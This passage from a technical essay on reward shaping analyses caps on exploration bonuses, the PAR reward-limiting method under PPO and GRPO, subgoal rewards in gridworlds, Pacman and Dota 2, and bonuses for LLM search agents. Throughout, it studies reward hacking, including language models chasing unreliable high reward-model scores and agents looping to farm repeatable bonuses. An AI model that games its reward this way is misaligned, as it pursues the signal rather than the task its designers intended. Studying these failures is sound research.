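Clipping also imposed a limit, but it failed completely, probably because the limit moved with the running average and so rose as the model learned to get higher scores. The rescaled version's win rate also fell with a second pass through the training data, while PAR's stayed high.

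PAR seems to work partly because it discourages the model from seeking very high scores, which were the least reliable. The reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts reasonably well up to a predicted probability of about 0.8, and less well above that. A limit can't correct mistakes below that level. A misleading response that earns an ordinary good score is like the robot with its eyes closed, and PAR would still reward it.

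The protection was also weaker under GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, training on the original score reduced the win rate from about 68% to 52% as the score rose. With PAR, the win rate still fell, but only to about 62%. Fu and colleagues believe that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the network that PPO uses to predict future rewards, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's normalisation may also weaken the protection. If several responses receive rewards between 0.990 and 0.999, GRPO rescales those small differences to a standard size, which restores part of the incentive that the sigmoid had removed.

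These experiments limited the main reward and included no exploration bonus, so they don't test the cap inequality. A designer using both limits would have to set them together. Under PAR, a response as good as the reference earns 0.5, and one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88. An exploration bonus of 0.4 is well below the maximum main reward of 1, but it would still be larger than the 0.38 earned by that improvement.

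## What a cap costs in learning speed

A bonus small enough to be safe may be too small to help. In ELLA's experiments, the bonus that was safe under the most cautious assumptions hardly affected learning speed, while one about 17 times larger clearly did. Safe bonuses can be useless in other methods too. In Mountain Car, the ordinary potential left the best policy unchanged but didn't help the car learn. A designer setting a cap therefore needs to know how small the bonus has to be and how well an agent learns from a bonus of that size.

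### How the safe bonus shrinks

If *n* behaviours each earn a once-only bonus *b*, the cap inequality takes the same form as ELLA's bound on λ:

$$b < \frac{\gamma^T R}{n},$$

where *R* is the task reward and *T* is the latest step at which the agent might finish. The table gives the limit on each bonus for a task reward of 1.

| Discount factor and latest finish | 5 behaviours | 50 behaviours | 500 behaviours |
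|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, any step | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| γ = 0.99, step 100 | 0.073 | 0.0073 | 0.00073 |
| γ = 0.99, step 500 | 0.0013 | 0.00013 | 0.000013 |

Longer tasks usually have more intermediate behaviours to reward, so *T* and *n* tend to grow together. A designer who moves from a 100-step task with 5 rewarded behaviours to a 500-step task with 50 has to cut each bonus from 0.073 to 0.00013, about 1/7,600 of the task reward.

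Limiting the running total instead of each bonus allows larger bonuses when there are many behaviours, but the agent may use up the total before it has tried them all. With γ = 1 and the total limited to just under 1, each of 50 behaviours could earn 0.1, but the agent would get no bonus after the ninth.

### When a small bonus gets lost

An agent can learn from a tiny bonus if nothing else affects its choices. Suppose a Q-learning robot is partway down the corridor, all its estimates are 0, and it earns 0.0001 for a step forward. That raises its estimate for stepping forward from that spot above 0, while its estimate for stepping back stays at 0, so it steps forward the next time it is there. A bonus of 100 would have led to the same choice.

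Size matters when the bonus has to compete with something that doesn't shrink along with it. Many programs, for example, also reward the policy for its entropy, so that it doesn't settle on one action too early. If the weight on entropy is τ, and one of two actions earns *g* more than the other, the best policy for that single choice picks the better action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

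With τ = 0.01, the agent picks the better action 99.9% of the time when that action's advantage is 0.073, 67% when it is 0.0073, and 53%, barely better than chance, when it is 0.0013. These figures don't apply to methods that rescale the rewards first, as GRPO does.

Random variation can also hide a small bonus. If returns vary between episodes with standard deviation σ, and the bonus gives one action an advantage of $g$ over another, the agent needs roughly $8\sigma^2/g^2$ episodes of each action before the difference in their average returns is twice its standard error. A bonus one-tenth the size therefore takes a hundred times as many episodes to detect. If the robot finishes its task by luck in 10% of episodes, σ is 0.3, and it needs about 135 episodes of each action to detect an advantage of 0.073, about 13,500 for 0.0073, and more than 400,000 for 0.0013.

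But an agent that already finishes one episode in ten needs a bonus less. Before the first success, the task reward is always 0, so any noise must come from elsewhere, such as random penalties or errors in a neural network's estimates.

The task reward can be just as hard to detect from a distance. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) measured the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. With a reward of 1 at the far end and nothing elsewhere, the smallest gap was 0.0024. The reward is worth $0.95^{59}$, or about 0.048, from the start of the chain, and a wasted step reduces that by 5%, which gives the 0.0024 gap.

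A capped bonus would improve this only slightly. If each of the 58 intermediate states earned an equal one-time bonus and the total had to stay below 0.048, each bonus could be at most about 0.0008. A wasted step at the start would delay all of them, which would widen the gap by about a third, to roughly 0.003. The agent would benefit from getting its first reward after one step instead of 59, but a noisy learner might not detect a gap that small.

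### Why scaling up every reward may not help

If a bonus of 0.0013 is too small, the designer could multiply both the bonus and the task reward by 100. The factor of 100 cancels from both sides of the cap inequality, so the bonus stays within the cap and its ratio to the task reward doesn't change.

Scaling all the rewards helps if the bonus is weighed against something of fixed size. With an entropy weight of 0.01, for example, a bonus of 0.13 determines the agent's choice almost completely. But if the noise comes from the task reward, scaling multiplies the noise too. The robot that succeeds 10% of the time now has returns with a standard deviation of 30 instead of 0.3, and it needs as many episodes as before to detect the bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the scaling factor. A Q-learning agent whose estimates start at 0 also behaves exactly as before, because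 all its estimates grow by the same factor.

Scaling every reward by a constant, as Mirchandani and colleagues suggested for ELLA, is most useful before the agent has succeeded at all. After that, a larger constant can't make the bonus stand out from the variation in the task reward, because it scales both equally.

### How subgoals save computation

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much work an algorithm saves when a designer rewards subgoals. It assumes that actions have predictable results and that each subgoal is *one-way*: the agent can reach it only once per episode. Picking up a key is one-way if the agent can't put it down again.

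Their algorithm, *synchronous value iteration*, keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the best return from each state and updates all the estimates at once:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_k(s')\big],$$

where *s′* is the state that action *a* leads to. All estimates start at 0. If only the goal earns a reward *B*, the first update gives a positive value to the states next to the goal, and each further update extends this by one step. After *k* updates, a state at distance *d* from the goal has the value $\gamma^{d-1}B$ if *d* is at most *k*, and 0 otherwise. A *greedy* agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, has nothing to follow until the positive values reach its starting state. The number of updates it needs is therefore its distance from the goal.

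If every route passes through the same one-way subgoals in the same order, and each earns a reward $B_I$, positive values spread back from all the subgoals at the same time. The agent only needs the values from the next subgoal to reach it. The number of updates needed falls to the number of steps in the longest stretch between consecutive subgoals, from the start to the first subgoal, or from the last subgoal to the goal. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, walls in a 4 × 4 grid force the agent to take an 8-step route, and two subgoals reduce the number of updates from 8 to 3. In the 50-step corridor, where every new step forward earns a bonus, the number would fall from 50 to 1.

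Neither count depends on the size of $B_I$. A subgoal reward of 0.0001 saves as many updates as one of 100, so a cap doesn't slow value iteration here. The agent still takes the shortest path, because the rewards are the same on every route. However, value iteration has no noise and updates every state without the agent visiting it. A learning agent has to find the subgoals first, so the fall from 8 to 3 doesn't predict how much faster it will learn.

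In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, agents learned much faster with bonuses for intermediate steps. In a small maze with a single path, agents earned 10 for reaching the goal and 1 for each marked square on the way. After 36 episodes of Q-learning, all 100 agents with these bonuses reached the goal, compared with 10 of the 100 without them. In a grid with three routes behind locked doors, agents also earned 2 for each key they picked up and each door they opened. After 40 episodes, 90 of 100 reached the goal, compared with 3 of those that earned only the task reward. Three algorithms that use neural networks, including PPO, also learned faster with the bonuses.

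### When there is more than one route

If the agent can choose between routes with different subgoals, the ratio of the task reward to the bonus starts to matter. Let *h* be the minimum distance between one subgoal and the next, and between any subgoal and the goal. Theorem 4.3 concerns states from which the agent has to pass a subgoal before it can reach the goal. A greedy agent in such a state goes to the nearest subgoal, after as many updates as that subgoal is steps away, if

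$$\frac{B}{B_I} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma^h} \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma + \gamma^h \leq 1.$$

The theorem adds a second range for the ratio, from $1/(1-\gamma^h)$ to $(1-\gamma)/\gamma^{1+h}$, for cases where $\gamma + \gamma^h$ is above 1. This seems to be a mistake, because the range is empty in those cases. With γ = 0.9 and *h* = 10, for example, the lower limit would be 1.54 and the upper limit 0.32. The range exists only when $\gamma + \gamma^h$ is below 1, where it raises the limit in the first condition.

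Even with that correction, the theorem covers few practical tasks. The subgoals have to be at least 22 steps apart when γ = 0.9 and at least 459 steps apart when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.9 and the subgoals are 30 steps apart, the task reward can be at most about 2.6 times a single bonus.

The theorem therefore limits the task reward relative to the bonus, while a cap does the opposite. If the task reward is large, the agent may pass up a nearby subgoal for a more distant one that leads to the goal sooner. This is a good choice if the agent has calculated far enough ahead, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a few updates are enough.

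Theorem 4.4 covers states from which the agent can reach the goal without passing another subgoal. Let *d* be the distance to the goal and $d_I$ the distance to the nearest subgoal. If $B/B_I$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma^h)$, the agent takes the shortest path to the goal, after at least *d* updates, when

$$d < d_I + \log_{1/\gamma}\!\left(\frac{B}{B_I + \gamma^h B}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad d < d_I + h - 1.$$

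For smaller ratios, the expression inside the logarithm is $(1-\gamma^h)B/B_I$. Suppose γ is 0.9, *h* is 5 and each subgoal earns 2. The goal can then be up to 2 steps further away than the nearest subgoal if the task reward is 10, and up to 3 steps further if it is 1,000.

A large task reward thus makes it harder to meet the condition in Theorem 4.3 and easier to meet the one in Theorem 4.4. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Zhai and colleagues found that agents succeeded well outside them. In their 4-Door grid, the shortest route to the goal takes 12 steps and a longer one takes 24 but passes more keys and doors, each worth 2. They trained Q-learning agents with γ = 0.9 and a task reward of either 10 or 1,000:

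| Training episodes | Successes out of 100, task reward 10 | Average steps | Successes out of 100, task reward 1,000 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 95.5 | 71 | 84.4 |
| 150 | 99 | 24.7 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 100 | 22.9 | 100 | 19.4 |
| 3,150 | 100 | 24.0 | 100 | 12.2 |

With a task reward of 10, every agent eventually took the 24-step route and collected 12 in bonuses, more than the task reward. Taking 12 extra steps reduced the discounted task reward by about 2.3, but the extra bonuses more than made up for that loss. With a task reward of 1,000, the same delay would have reduced the discounted task reward by about 225, so the agents learned to take the shortest route or one close to it.

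This is the best evidence that a cap need not slow learning. The overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect Q-learning, so a task reward of 1,000 with bonuses of 2 has the same effect as a task reward of 10 with bonuses of 0.02. The bonuses on the long route would then total 0.12, about 1% of the task reward. The agents with these relatively small bonuses learned to reach the goal at least as quickly, and they gave up the detour later. But actions in this grid have predictable results, so the agents had little noise to deal with.

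### What a smaller bonus cost in Pacman

Zhai and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents to play Pacman, where a small bonus did slow learning down. The player wins by eating every food pellet before a ghost catches it. The reward was always +10 for winning and −10 for losing, while the rewards for eating a pellet and for surviving a step varied. The table shows the share of 1,000 test games that agents won after different amounts of training.

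| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Cutting the pellet reward from 10 to 1 reduced the win rate after 1,000 episodes from 93.6% to 78.0%. By 2,500 episodes the difference had disappeared. The early gap probably arose because the penalty for getting caught stayed at 10, which was now ten times the pellet reward. An agent that has often lost near a pellet needs a larger reward to go back for it.

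Each pellet was worth 10, as much as winning, so the total was far above any cap. This did no harm because the pellets, like the bonuses in the 50-step corridor, can be collected only once and all lie on the way to the goal, so the agent gives up no reward by finishing. A designer can make bonuses like these as large as learning requires.

The survival reward was ten times smaller than the largest pellet reward but did far more damage. An agent can earn it at every step without eating anything, and stops earning it after winning because the game ends. The agents concentrated on dodging the ghost, which usually caught them.

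### How small a repeatable bonus has to be

In Zhai and colleagues' simplest failing case, an agent on a small grid can stay on one square by walking into a wall, and it earns a bonus of $B_I$ = 100 each time. Reaching the goal earns *B* = 10, and γ is 0.9. As with the endless loop in *Reasoning without Regret*, the return from staying forever is the bonus divided by 1 − γ. That is 1,000 here, so the greedy agent never leaves, however many updates the algorithm makes. For the agent to prefer the goal, the repeatable bonus would have to be below 1 if the goal is next to that square, or below 0.39 if it is 10 steps away. A bonus of 100 would be harmless if the agent could earn it only once.

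Zhai and colleagues recommend small rewards for subgoals that the agent can revisit, and cite the rewards OpenAI used to train its system for the video game Dota 2. Winning earned 5. Destroying a tower, which a team can do only once per tower, earned between 2.25 and 4.5, and destroying barracks earned 6, more than winning. Gaining gold, which players do throughout the game, earned 0.006. But keeping each reward small doesn't cap the total, since about 830 rewards of 0.006 add up to as much as a win.

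### How to divide the bonus among subgoals

A cap limits the total bonus, but the designer still chooses how much each subgoal earns, and that choice can affect how fast the agent learns. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid and kept the roughly 5,000 whose best policy was the desired one. Q-learning reached that policy much faster with some of these than with others.

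They then tested subgoals on the 60-state chain. In the basic version, the goal gave a reward of 1 and every other state gave −1. The next version made every third state a subgoal with a reward of −0.7. The agent learned more slowly with these equal subgoal rewards than with no subgoals. When a program chose the subgoal rewards instead, it gave larger rewards to subgoals nearer the goal, and the agent learned significantly faster than with equal rewards.

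Sowerby and colleagues explain this partly by how far ahead the agent has to look. They measure this with the *subjective discount*, the lowest discount factor at which the rewards still lead to the desired policy. When it is lower, the agent can choose correctly while giving less weight to the distant future. The subjective discount was about 0.95 with equal subgoal rewards, 0.92 with no subgoal rewards, and 0.82 with rising ones.

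Rising rewards also counteract discounting. With γ = 0.95 and a subgoal every three steps, each reward would have to be about 17% larger than the one before to be worth the same from the start of the chain. Over 19 subgoals, the last reward would be about 16 times as large as the first. A designer with a fixed total could therefore shift some of the reward from early subgoals to later ones.

The result doesn't transfer directly to once-only bonuses, because Sowerby and colleagues' agents received a state's reward on every visit. This is why the equal subgoal rewards had to stay so close to the ordinary step cost, and why the program kept all the intermediate rewards negative when it set a separate reward for each state. With once-only bonuses, a designer could make the differences between rewards larger.

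### The case for paying no bonus

If the agent can learn from the task reward alone, the designer can leave out the exploration bonus and avoid farming without a cap, detector or schedule. In Pacman, agents with no bonus won almost no games for the first 1,000 episodes, but they won 89.5% after 1,500 and 96.0% after 2,500. Adding the bonus saved perhaps 500 to 1,000 episodes, and a designer whose simulator takes little compute might prefer to run those episodes. The penalty for losing helped because it gave the agents something to learn from before their first win.

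A penalty for every step can also encourage exploration. If the penalty is 1 per step, a Q-learning agent's initial estimates of 0 are too high, which, as Wiewiora noted, keeps it trying new actions. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons in which, under these conditions, the time to learn a good policy grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. On the 60-state chain, the step penalty raised the smallest action gap from 0.0024 to 0.0485, and agents learned faster.

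An agent can't collect extra reward from a per-step penalty, but it may try to escape the penalty without completing the task. If falling off a cliff ends the episode, the agent may learn to jump. A per-step penalty also does little to help a basic policy-gradient agent that always runs out of time, because every failed episode then has the same return.

Language-model agents often have less need of a bonus because they succeed at some tasks before training. This may be why the bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a new set of passages brought no clear benefit in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. On questions that required two dependent searches, the starting model answered correctly in 36% of single attempts, so the task reward was far from sparse. The test counted how many of 100 such questions each agent could answer at least once in 64 attempts:

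| Agent | Questions answered | Gained since the start | Lost since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | – | – |
| Task reward alone | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Task reward plus bonus | 78 | 4 | 3 |

A memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the run with the bonus early, so its score comes from step 700 of a planned 1,000. The agent without a bonus had also reached only 78 questions by step 850, so its extra training could explain the whole difference. Even with equal training, a difference of three questions out of 100 would be weak evidence.

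*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) provides more direct evidence for using the task reward alone. Its search agents earned an extra reward when the documents they retrieved contained the correct answer, even if their final answer was wrong. The extra reward didn't significantly improve results with either PPO or GRPO, and increasing its weight consistently made them worse. The task reward may already have been enough to teach retrieval, since an agent often has to find the right document before it can answer correctly.

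Researchers disagree about how far this applies. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes recent work that adds rewards for individual searches because it treats a single reward for the final answer as too sparse. The paper also notes that the main systems for training search agents don't isolate the effect of the reward's form. Search-R1, for example, rewards only an exact match with the correct answer and leaves richer rewards to later work. A system with extra rewards may therefore score higher for other reasons.

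The task reward alone is a poor choice when the agent almost never succeeds because, like a gated bonus, it gives the agent nothing to learn from before the first success. A designer can gauge how serious this problem is by letting the untrained agent attempt the task a few hundred times and counting the successes.
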